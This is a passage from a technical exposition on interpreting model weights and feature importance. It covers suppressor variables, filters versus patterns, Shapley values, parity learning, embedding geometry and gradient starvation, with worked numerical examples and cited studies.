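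*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the uninformative input has the larger weight. Brain researchers, for whom the paper is written, often train a classifier to tell two mental states apart and then treat its weights as a map of where the brain activity differs. In the example, two channels record two classes of trial, such as imagined movements of the left and right hand. The average readings are (1.5, 0) for one class and (−1.5, 0) for the other, so only the first channel distinguishes them. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30.

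To get the weights, we label the classes +1 and −1 and assume that they are equally common. The covariances with the label are then 1.5 and 0. The overall variance of the first input is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, because it includes the gap between the classes, and the other entries of Σ stay the same. The determinant is 3.27 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.4005, and the solution is

w₁ = 1.5 × 0.15/0.4005 ≈ 0.56

w₂ = 1.5 × 0.30/0.4005 ≈ 1.12

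The second input has the same distribution in both classes, but its weight is exactly twice that of the first input because it cancels noise in the first. Within a class, the expected noise in the first input is −2 times the second input, so adding twice the second input removes the predictable part. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, and the correlation with the label rises from 0.83 for the first input alone to 0.92 for the combination.

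Some of the second input's large weight comes from its small scale. When we multiply each weight by its input's standard deviation, we get about 1.02 and 0.44, so the second weight drops to 43% of the first. The remaining weight comes from the correlation between the inputs, since the two-input formula with r₂ = 0 makes the second standardised weight −ρ times the first, and ρ is −0.43 here.

This ratio can't exceed 1 in size, so with only two inputs, a pure suppressor can't have a larger standardised weight than the informative input. A third input makes this possible. Suppose two inputs each equal the target plus a shared noise d plus some noise of their own, and the third input is d itself. If the target and all the noises are independent with variance 1, the best weights are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. After standardising, they are 0.58, 0.58 and −0.67. The uninformative input still has the largest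 weight in size because it has to cancel d in both of the other inputs.

The suppressor's weight appears late in training. If both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.3, the first step sets them to 0.45 and 0, in proportion to the covariances. The predictions now contain the first channel's noise, which correlates with the second channel, so the second weight starts to rise at the second step. After 17 steps both weights are about 0.50, and after 100 they are 0.56 and 1.10. Stopping early would leave weights that match the correlations better, but the model would predict less well.

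### What weight decay changes

With several inputs, the solution of ridge regression with weight decay of strength λ is

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix. In the two-channel example, the ratio of the second weight to the first becomes 0.30/(0.15 + λ). The last column of the table shows the correlation between the model's output and the label.

| λ | First weight | Second weight | Ratio | Correlation with label |
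|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

When λ is much larger than the entries of Σ, the matrix Σ + λI is almost λI, and the weights are close to c/λ. Strong regularisation therefore makes the weights resemble the input-target covariances, much as they do after the first training step. In the balance at the end of training, the weights are so small that the remaining error is nearly equal to the target.

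The penalty that produces this resemblance also makes the model's predictions worse. At λ = 10 the model barely cancels noise, and its output correlates with the label no better than the first channel does alone. The ratio also falls partly because of the units, since the second channel has a small variance and needs a large weight to have any influence. If we standardise both channels first, the ratio is 0.43/(1 + λ), which gives 0.43 without a penalty, 0.21 at λ = 1 and 0.04 at λ = 10.

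### Several copies of one input

Duplicated inputs produce the opposite error, where inputs that correlate strongly with the target get small weights. In the three-point example from the start, the best weight is −0.5. If we enter the same input twice, Σ has no inverse, and any two weights that add up to −0.5 make the same predictions.

The training procedure determines how the total weight is divided between the copies. The copies always have equal gradients, so gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of −0.25. Equal gradients also preserve any difference between the starting weights. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at −0.05 and −0.45, and one copy looks almost irrelevant. Weight decay restores the even split because it has the smallest sum of squares. An L1 penalty is the same for every split in which both weights are negative or zero, so the result depends on the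 optimisation algorithm.

If there are ten copies of an input and the weight is split evenly among them, each copy gets a weight of −0.05, although its correlation with the target is still −0.87. Exact copies are rare, but near-copies behave similarly. If two standardised inputs each have correlation r with the target and ρ with each other, each gets a weight of r/(1 + ρ), which approaches r/2 as ρ approaches 1.

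Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that how a model divides weight among correlated inputs matters to someone searching for causes. They used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to pick a few inputs from a correlated group, and an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights to the lasso's L1 penalty and spreads weight across the group. For each gene, they multiplied the weight by the gene's deviation from its average, which corrects for units, and ranked the genes by the average size of this product. The elastic net's ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the lasso's, so a gene's rank partly reflects the choice of penalty even after this correction.

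### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues recommend distinguishing filters from patterns, which people easily confuse. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the inputs, and a pattern gives the strength and sign of that signal in each input. In the clothes example, the filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0), because only the first reading contains body weight.

The two lists belong to models that run in opposite directions. A backward model computes the signal from the inputs, while a forward model describes each input as a multiple of the signal plus noise. Haufe and colleagues prove that a linear backward model has exactly one forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. If the backward model has a single output, the conversion is

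a = Σw / variance of the output

where w is the filter and a is the pattern. Since Σw is the list of covariances between the inputs and the output, each entry of the pattern is the slope of a straight-line fit of that input to the output. With several outputs, the filters form the columns of a matrix W and the patterns the columns of A = ΣWS⁻¹, where S is the covariance matrix of the outputs.

In the two-channel example, Σw is (1.5, 0) and the output's variance is 0.84, so the pattern is (1.78, 0). It correctly gives the second channel zero. But Σw is also c, the list of input-target covariances used to compute the solution, because multiplying by Σ undoes the inverse in a least-squares model. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that such a pattern adds no information beyond each input's own covariance with the target. In this case, finding which inputs carry the target doesn't require a model.

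For a regularised model, the conversion doesn't return c exactly. At λ = 1 in the same example, the second entry of the pattern is −0.08 times the first instead of zero, because the regularised model leaves some noise in its output and that noise correlates with the second channel. A pattern describes the signal that the model extracts, which may not be the signal the researcher intended to study.

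Filters and patterns are proportional if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. To measure how much they differ otherwise, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each, with 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A much stronger distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, with and without penalties, then correlated its weights with the true signal pattern.

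That correlation was 0.44 for the unpenalised weights, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. After conversion to patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three. The filters consistently had large weights in the upper right corner, where the distractor was present without the signal. These weights hardly varied between datasets, so they would have passed a significance test.

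Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not make weights interpretable. This does not contradict the ridge calculation, because they chose the strength of each penalty by how accurately the model predicted held-out data. A penalty strong enough to remove the suppressors would have made the predictions worse, so they would not have chosen it.

In the simulation, the covariance of each channel with the class label also recovered the signal about as well as the patterns did, while the correlation scored only 0.87. The distractor inflated the standard deviation of the channels in the upper left corner, which lowered their correlation with the label but did not change their covariance with it. Dividing by the standard deviation, as correlation does, helps when inputs have different units, but it can hide a signal in a noisy channel.

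Scalp recordings provide some evidence beyond simulations. Electrical activity spreads smoothly through the head, so a single source in the brain should produce a smooth map over the electrodes. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythmic signals from a five-minute recording with 59 electrodes, then looked for the single source that best explained each pattern and each filter. The fits had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. One limitation of patterns is that if two brain processes usually occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight the channels that carry the other.

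### How often suppressors mislead

A constructed example proves that weights can mislead, but not that they usually do. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) object that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with weak signals. To test a wider range, they used a resting-state recording from electrodes inside the skull of one patient with epilepsy. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions, A and B, and added an artificial signal to the A trials on some of the 38 usable electrodes. The noise was therefore real, and they knew which electrodes carried the signal.

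The number of electrodes with a signal ranged from 2 to 38, and the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 1 to 8. Two linear classifiers were trained in each case. One was a support vector machine, which places the boundary where the gap between the classes is widest. The other was a sparse method that groups the weights by electrode and favours a few electrodes. An electrode without a signal counted as a false positive when it ranked too high by its contribution to a classifier.

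Both classifiers produced false positives, but only when the signal was weak, and the sparse method produced fewer. Electrodes without a signal rarely reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and spread over many electrodes. Averaged over all conditions, the cosine similarity between the support vector machine's weights and the true signal was 0.66 for individual time points and 0.84 for whole electrodes. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives at signal-to-noise ratios above 4, which Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda attribute to a correction for multiple tests that was too lenient.

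The result is reassuring for recordings of this kind, but the two studies varied different things. A suppressor's weight depends on how the noise in different inputs correlates, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say they did not vary these correlations. They used the ones already present in one patient's electrode recordings.

The choice of classifier may also matter. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best linear classifier for any two-channel problem like the one above. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the other channel's weight is −κs₁/s₂, where κ is the correlation between the noise in the two channels and s₁ and s₂ are the noise's standard deviations. This ratio does not depend on the signal's strength, so in the example it would stay at 2 however far apart the classes were. The standardised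 ratio would fall, however, from 0.43 with class means of ±1.5 to 0.15 with means of ±5. A support vector machine instead finds the widest gap between the classes, which lies mostly along the signal when the signal far exceeds the noise. A strong signal may therefore reduce the effect of correlated noise on a support vector machine's raw weights more than on those of a least-squares model.

### Rankings computed from a network's weights

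A network with a hidden layer has no single weight per input, so ranking the inputs requires combining weights from both layers. Garson's algorithm, an early method, ignores the weights' signs. It divides the size of each hidden neuron's outgoing weight among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of the weights connecting them to that neuron, then adds up each input's shares. Olden's connection-weight method keeps the signs. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, then adds up the products for that input.

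The signs of the weights matter when paths cancel. In the earlier example of an input with two weights of 5 but no effect on the output, Garson's algorithm can still give the input a large share. Olden's method correctly gives it 5 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = 0. However, this sum ignores the nonlinear steps, as do the expanded weights that Voss and colleagues computed for InceptionV1.

Neither method accounts for correlations between inputs. If we write the two-channel classifier as a network with one linear hidden neuron, Garson's algorithm gives the informative channel a third of the importance and the suppressor two thirds. Olden's method gives them 0.56 and 1.12, which are the original weights. If we duplicate an input and split its weight evenly between the copies, both methods give each copy half the original score.

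In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested weights and a range of newer ranking methods on data with known correlations. They simulated 100 datasets of 8-by-8 images at each of several signal strengths, with the same arrangement of signal and distractor as in the earlier simulation. They trained logistic regression and an equivalent single-layer neural network to classify the images. They scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen pixel that carried the signal ranked above a randomly chosen pixel that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

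At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, and patterns also ranked the pixels almost perfectly. The weights assigned considerable importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor. Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops when one input's values are shuffled, scored only about 0.6 and rated the distractor corner above the lower left corner, where the signal appeared without the distractor. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example and reads off its weights, also scored only about 0.6.

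These scores depend on what the rankings are supposed to find. Shuffling a distractor pixel makes the predictions worse because the classifier uses that pixel to cancel noise. Permutation importance correctly identified the pixels the classifier used, but it scored badly because the test graded the rankings on something else.

### Two meanings of "important"

Wilming and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether an input counts as important because it influences the model's output or because it is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people who see a highlighted input usually assume it is associated with the target, so an explanation method should not highlight inputs that aren't.

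In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) propose a formal requirement that an explanation method give an input a significantly non-zero score only if the input and the target are statistically dependent. They call this the statistical association property. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted may wrongly conclude that older patients are more at risk.

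A hiring model may have a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex either because it exploits a relation between the attribute and job performance or because it removes the attribute's influence from some other input. The weight alone isn't enough to tell which. The covariance of the output with the attribute is more informative, since it is zero if the model has removed the influence completely.

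Chen and colleagues take a less absolute position, arguing that the right meaning depends on the application. They study Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the model's expected output changes with each, and averages these changes over every possible order. The expected output depends on how we fill in the inputs that are still hidden. The interventional version draws them without regard to the revealed inputs, while the observational version draws them from examples consistent with the revealed inputs.

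In a linear model, the interventional value of an input is its weight times its deviation from the average, so an input that the model ignores gets no credit. The observational version can give credit to such an input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model, but it received credit when they included it in the observational calculation, because it correlates with the inputs that the model uses. They suggest that this could help reveal a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute.

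They call interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data", and compared them on two tasks. For loan applicants, they trained a model to predict default and replaced each applicant's inputs with average values, starting with the inputs that had the highest Shapley values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more, which suits an applicant who wants to change this model's decision. In the gene experiment with the lasso, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, which suits a biologist who wants to find genes that matter whether or not this model selected them.

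But being true to the data in this sense doesn't guarantee the association property. In the clothes example, revealing the weight of the clothes first doesn't change the expected output, but revealing it second does, because we can then subtract it from the first reading. The average change over the two orders is not zero, so the suppressor gets credit. Wilming and colleagues prove that both versions of Shapley values also credit the suppressor in their two-channel classifier.

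| Measure | Ignored input that correlates with used inputs | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, or interventional Shapley value | no credit | credit |
| Loss of accuracy after shuffling | no credit | credit |
| Observational Shapley value | credit | credit |
| Pattern (covariance with the output) | credit | no credit |

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as a source of controversy.

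Part of the disagreement concerns what it means to change an input. In one of their examples, Haufe and colleagues argue that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the model's output, which casts doubt on whether the model uses it. In the clothes example, a change in the world, such as putting on a heavy coat, raises both readings and leaves the prediction the same. Editing the second reading as it enters the model, with the first held fixed, changes the prediction one for one. If use is defined by changing an input while keeping the network fixed, the model uses the second reading, but this does not mean that heavier clothes lead to a different prediction.

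The association property has its own difficulty when the target is nonlinear. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends patterns to such targets by fitting a linear model around one example and converting its weights with nearby data. The conversion uses the fitted model's output rather than the true target, because using the true target would explain the task instead of the model. In the paper's small test, the target is the sign of the product of two independent signals. Two inputs each carry one signal plus or minus a shared noise, and a third input is the noise itself. The ordinary local weights give the third input substantial importance, and the conversion reduces it almost to zero. However, neither of the first two inputs is associated with the target on its own, because each signal is equally likely to be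 positive or negative, which makes the sign of the product independent of the other signal. A strict test of each input alone would therefore reject the two informative inputs along with the suppressor.

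## Targets that no single input predicts

Two inputs can determine a target completely even when neither predicts it alone. For example, x₁ and x₂ could be the results of two coin tosses, each recorded as +1 or −1, with their product as the target. The target is then +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. If x₁ is +1, the target equals x₂, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

Both inputs and the target average zero, so the covariance of x₁ with the target is the average of x₁ × x₁x₂. Since x₁² is always 1, this is the average of x₂, which is zero. By the same argument, the covariance of x₂ with the target is also zero. The least-squares weights Σ⁻¹c are therefore zero, and the best linear model predicts 0 for every example. Each input is also statistically independent of the target, so plotting one against the other would not reveal the relation. Such a plot would have revealed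 it in the earlier example, where the target was the square of the input.

### A network whose path weights cancel

Four rectifier neurons (ReLU for short) are enough to compute the product exactly:

output = ½ [ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)]

Each of the four possible input patterns activates exactly one neuron. Its activation is 2, and multiplying this by the neuron's output weight of ½ or −½ gives the correct answer. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give the same network, with its sign flipped for the target −x₁x₂, as the smallest optimal classifier among networks without biases.

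Every first-layer weight in this network is 1 or −1, but whether the inputs look important depends on how we summarise the weights.

| Summary | Value for either input |
|---|---|
| Covariance with the target | 0 |
| Weight in the best linear model | 0 |
| Sum of weight products along all paths (Olden's method) | 0 |
| Share of importance (Garson's algorithm) | ½ |
| Sum of squared first-layer weights | 4 |

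The four path products for x₁ are ½, −½, −½ and ½, which add up to zero. The network still uses both inputs. Flipping x₁ always flips the output, and setting x₁ to zero makes the output zero for every example.

A rectifier outputs half its input plus half the input's absolute value. In this network, the linear halves cancel within each pair of neurons, leaving ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|). The entire output therefore comes from the absolute values, which the path products leave out.

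With biases, a network with only two hidden neurons can also give the right answer for all four patterns. One such network is 1 − ReLU(s + 2) + 2 ReLU(s), where s = x₁ + x₂. Its path products add up to 1 for each input. Replacing s with −s gives another correct network, in which they add up to −1. So the path sum can be positive, negative or zero for the same data and the same predictions, and its sign depends only on which solution training finds.

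### Where the learning signal comes from

A linear model that starts with zero weights never moves on this task, because every gradient is a covariance and every covariance is zero. A network with small random weights can learn it because its neurons are active on only some of the examples. While the network's output is still close to zero, the error is roughly minus the target. Gradient descent then changes a neuron's weight on input i in proportion to

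output weight × average of (xᵢ × target × gate)

where the gate is 1 if the neuron is active on an example and 0 if not. Without the gate, this average would be the input's covariance with the target. With it, the average covers only the examples that activate the neuron, and an input can correlate with the target on that subset.

A neuron with weights of 0.2 on x₁ and 0.1 on x₂ is active exactly when x₁ is +1. On those examples the target equals x₂, so if the output weight is positive, the weight on x₂ grows while the weight on x₁ doesn't change. Once the weight on x₂ is larger, the neuron is active exactly when x₂ is +1, and the weight on x₁ grows instead. The two weights therefore rise roughly together, and the neuron ends up computing a multiple of ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If the output weight is negative, the weight on x₂ falls below zero, and the neuron approaches a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂).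 Other starting signs lead to the remaining two neurons of the exact solution.

If there are also many irrelevant inputs, they mostly determine when a neuron is active, and the useful correlation on its active examples is weak. Glasgow (2023) proves in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, can still find the product of two signs among d inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, SGD needs about d examples in total, while a network whose weights stay close to their random starting values needs about d².

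In the first phase of this proof, the neurons develop almost independently, and in many of them the component of the weights along x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ grows exponentially. Only a small fraction of the neurons have to succeed, because the two layers speed up each other's growth, as they do in a two-layer linear network.

### Products of more than two signs

A parity is the product of k of d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the learner isn't told which k. Parities are hard to learn because each one has zero correlation with the product of any other set of inputs. If the target is the product of four inputs, a guess that includes three of them does no better than a guess that includes none. Methods that rely on noisy averages over the data, such as SGD, generally need on the order of dᵏ steps.

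Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary training solves small cases in a number of steps not far from this limit. They trained 15 kinds of network, including rectifier networks with a hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, on products of 2, 3 or 4 signs among 10, 20 or 30 inputs. They also varied the loss, the random start and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials.

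The gate again provides the signal. Barak and colleagues start with a single neuron whose weights are all 1, so it is active when most of its inputs are +1. Suppose there are five inputs and the target is x₁x₂. For x₁, multiplying the input by the target leaves x₂, and the average of x₂ × gate over all 32 input patterns is 3/16. For the irrelevant x₃, the average of x₁x₂x₃ × gate is −1/16. So if the output weight is positive, the first step raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three by a third as much, even though a single neuron of this kind can't compute the product.

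The signal weakens quickly as k grows. With 51 inputs and the same starting weights, the average for a relevant input is about 0.056 when k = 2 and 0.0011 when k = 4, about 49 times smaller. Sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the weaker signal takes about 2,400 times as many examples to detect. The proof for complete networks covers only even k and needs batches of roughly dᵏ examples, so it doesn't explain why training also worked with one example at a time.

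In most of the experiments, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply. None of a million trials succeeded very early, as a few should have if training were wandering at random until it found the answer. Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start, which showed gradual progress while the loss and accuracy hardly moved. In these networks, the weights reflect the relation well before the predictions do.

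### Competition from a correlated input

Real data usually contain some inputs that correlate with the target. LaBonte and Muthukumar add such an input to the two-sign problem. This third input, x₃, equals the target except in a fraction λ of examples, so its covariance with the target is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if λ = 0.1. Since x₁ and x₂ together predict the target perfectly, x₃ is unnecessary.

The network nevertheless learns x₃ first, because the weights on x₃ grow in proportion to its ordinary covariance with the target. The network then predicts most examples confidently, so their errors shrink and leave little gradient for learning the product. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if λ is small enough relative to the number of inputs, accuracy approaches 100% where x₃ agrees with the target and 0% where it disagrees. This remains true after about as many steps as the network would need to learn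 the product without x₃. The network then has large weights on x₃, which predicts the target imperfectly, and small weights on the two inputs that jointly determine it.

In simulations with 100 inputs and a larger λ, the network eventually learned the product. Some neurons came to rely on x₁ and x₂ while others kept relying on x₃, so the large weights on x₃ partly reflected an earlier stage of training. A simplified calculation for one neuron suggests how much the exceptions matter. Once x₃ is learned, the weights for the product grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 but 0.09 for λ = 0.01.

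### Finding the inputs without correlations

The path products fail on the two-sign problem because positive and negative effects cancel. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this cancellation because its diagonal averages squared effects. The derivative of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 0, but its square averages 1. The diagonal is therefore positive for both relevant inputs and zero for every irrelevant one.

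Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the recursive feature machine, which fits a kernel method, reweights the inputs with the AGOP of the fitted function, and repeats. Besides testing on tabular datasets, Boix-Adsera and colleagues tried this method and their new version, based on the Features at Convergence Theorem, on parities with 50 inputs. They ran each method for five rounds.

| Signs in the product | Possible choices among 50 inputs | Training examples |
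|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 500 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 50,000 |

Both versions learned all three tasks. Their feature matrices were very similar, and the large entries were on the relevant inputs, even though none of those inputs correlates with the target. With only 25,000 examples and four signs, the new version also went through a sudden transition like the one in neural networks. It became unstable if it kept running after finding the solution, so the matrix is reliable only if one stops in time.

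Such a matrix identifies which inputs the target depends on but not how they combine. For the target x₁x₂x₃x₄, the AGOP has a 1 on the diagonal for each of the four inputs and zeros elsewhere. The target x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has the same AGOP.

### Geometry that comes from the task

So far the inputs have been single numbers, but many networks take names, words or other symbols. They give each symbol an embedding, a list of trained weights that represents it in later layers. When symbols occur together in the data, this can arrange their embeddings in clusters or circles, as it does for the names of the months, but a task can produce similar shapes without co-occurrence. So closeness between two embeddings, which people often take as a sign that the symbols occur together, can have another cause.

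Modular addition is the standard example. The network receives two whole numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 2, this is the same task as the sign product, with 0 written for +1 and 1 for −1. With modulus 113, there are 12,769 pairs, and each value of either number occurs exactly once with every answer, so neither number alone predicts the answer. All pairs of numbers also occur equally often.

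Networks often solve the task by placing the numbers on circles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, or 60 degrees after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the remainder of 14 after division by 12. A network can do the same with the sine and cosine of each angle, because

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar formula gives the sine. It then chooses the answer whose position best matches the combined angle. Neighbours on such a circle needn't be consecutive numbers, because one step in the number may correspond to several steps around the circle.

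Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, provide good evidence that the task shapes the weights. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, giving each number its own set of inputs. After training on addition, the part of WᵀW that links the first number to the second had nearly equal entries along each diagonal, forming stripes. The network trained on multiplication showed no obvious stripes until the researchers reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. The two tasks use the same pairs of numbers and differ only in their answers, so co-occurrence can't explain the different arrangements.

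On all four tasks, the correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP was 0.92 to 0.96, in line with the Neural Feature Ansatz. The stripes also help the network learn. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random striped matrix and trained on 17.5% of the pairs, networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data. Without the transformation, networks had not reached 100% after 3,000 passes.

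### Presence and value

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain such arrangements by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property, such as "this word is *cat*", that a linear classifier can read from the network's activations. Detecting it doesn't require the classes to be arranged in any particular way, so if related words end up close together, the cause is correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions. A value-coding feature is a number, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, that a linear function of the activations can recover. Plotting several such numbers together produces a shape, such as a map or a circle, even if no items in the data occur together more often than others.

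Prieto and colleagues tested this on a map. They trained a network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. The network received only the identity of each city, and no pair occurred more than once. Subtracting coordinates is an easy way to find a direction, so they expected the network to learn the coordinates. They then fitted a linear model to predict the coordinates of some cities from their embeddings. On held-out cities, the model explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates.

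In the city task, however, single inputs do correlate with the target. Seattle is in the far north-west, so if it is one of the two cities, we can often guess the direction without knowing the other. Neighbouring cities also have similar directions to most other places, so giving them similar embeddings directly helps the network predict the target. This explanation fails for modular addition, because adding the same number to two different numbers never gives the same answer. The city embeddings reflect relations with the target but not co-occurrence between cities, while the circles in modular addition reflect neither co-occurrence nor correlations of single inputs with the target.

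Recovering a value doesn't prove that the network uses it, so Prieto and colleagues ablated the embeddings in two ways. In one they kept only the directions that carry the values, and in the other they removed only those directions. For modular addition, those directions carried the sines and cosines of the frequencies the network relied on.

| Condition | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
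|---|---|---|
| Full embeddings | 97.94% | 100.00% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.16% | 93.99% |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22.43% | 3.11% |

Keeping only the value-coding directions removed more than 90% of the dimensions but lowered accuracy by only about 5 to 6 percentage points. The main text describes replacing the discarded parts with their averages, while the table's caption describes setting them to zero, but both are forms of ablation. The network clearly depends on the coordinates and the circles, but not on them alone. When only the circles remained, the loss on modular addition rose from 0.0001 to 0.16, so the other directions contributed something to the network's confidence and to the last few per cent of its accuracy. Part of the gap between 22% and 3% in the bottom row comes from the number of possible answers, since guessing at random would be right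 one time in 8 for the cities and one time in 113 for modular addition.

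## Signals that predict the target but are not used

Suppose a logistic regression predicts a label that is +1 or −1 equally often. The model turns a weighted sum of its two inputs into a probability and is trained on cross-entropy. The first input always equals 3 times the label, and the second always equals the label. Both inputs have a correlation of 1 with the label, so either one alone predicts it perfectly.

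Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the average of

label × input × (1 − probability of the correct label)

The last factor is the error signal, which both inputs share. Since label × input is always 3 for the first input and 1 for the second, weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 3:1. Each input contributes its weight times its value to the output, so the contributions are in the ratio 9:1. Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation, 3 or 1, to correct for units also gives 9:1.

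We measure training time as the number of steps times a small learning rate. At time 10, the weights are about 1.37 and 0.46, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, so the error signal is 0.01. If we train on the second input alone for the same time, its weight reaches 2.18 and the error signal is still 0.10. The second weight grows less when we train on both inputs because the stronger input removes most of the error that would have increased it.

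The model still uses the second input, since changing it changes the output. But the second input never decides the answer, because when the two inputs disagree, the first contributes 4.11 in one direction and the second only 0.46 in the other. As with duplicated inputs under least squares, many pairs of weights would classify every example correctly, and which pair the model ends up with depends on the course of training.

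A second layer widens the gap. Suppose each input has its own linear hidden neuron, with equal incoming and outgoing weights whose product starts at 0.01. This product is the input's effective weight, and it now grows in proportion to its own size as well as to the input's amplitude. When the output reaches the same total of 4.57, the effective weights are about 1.51 and 0.053, and the inputs' contributions are in the ratio 85:1.

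### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which a feature present in every example slows the learning of one present in only some. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a theory of this effect for networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. They treat the output as a linear function of the weights, which is accurate for very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. They prove that when two features can classify some of the same examples, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

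In their simplest experiment, they trained a network with 500 hidden rectifier neurons to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. Shifting the crescents slightly opened a gap of 0.1, wide enough for a straight line, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

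As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replace weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. The penalty stops the network from lowering its loss by becoming more and more confident from one feature. It would not help in the two-input model, because a penalty on the output changes both gradients by the same factor. It can only work if some examples separate the two features.

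One test of spectral decoupling used coloured handwritten digits, and the network had to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. Both networks scored 9.4% when the images contained only colour, so the network trained with spectral decoupling still relied on colour but had also learned to use shape.

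Colour was the better predictor in training, so preferring it was statistically sensible, and the experiment doesn't show a network ignoring an equally good signal. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the settings with access to the test data. A second experiment, on photographs of celebrities, is closer to practice. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network was 94.6% accurate overall but 40.4% accurate on the group where it did worst. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy by three points.

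### Simple features before complex ones

A network can also fail to use a predictive feature because doing so requires a more complicated function. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but some need more complicated boundaries. A linear feature is above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones, so a piecewise linear classifier needs one piece to separate them. Along a five-slab feature, the two classes occupy five alternating bands, so the classifier needs four pieces.

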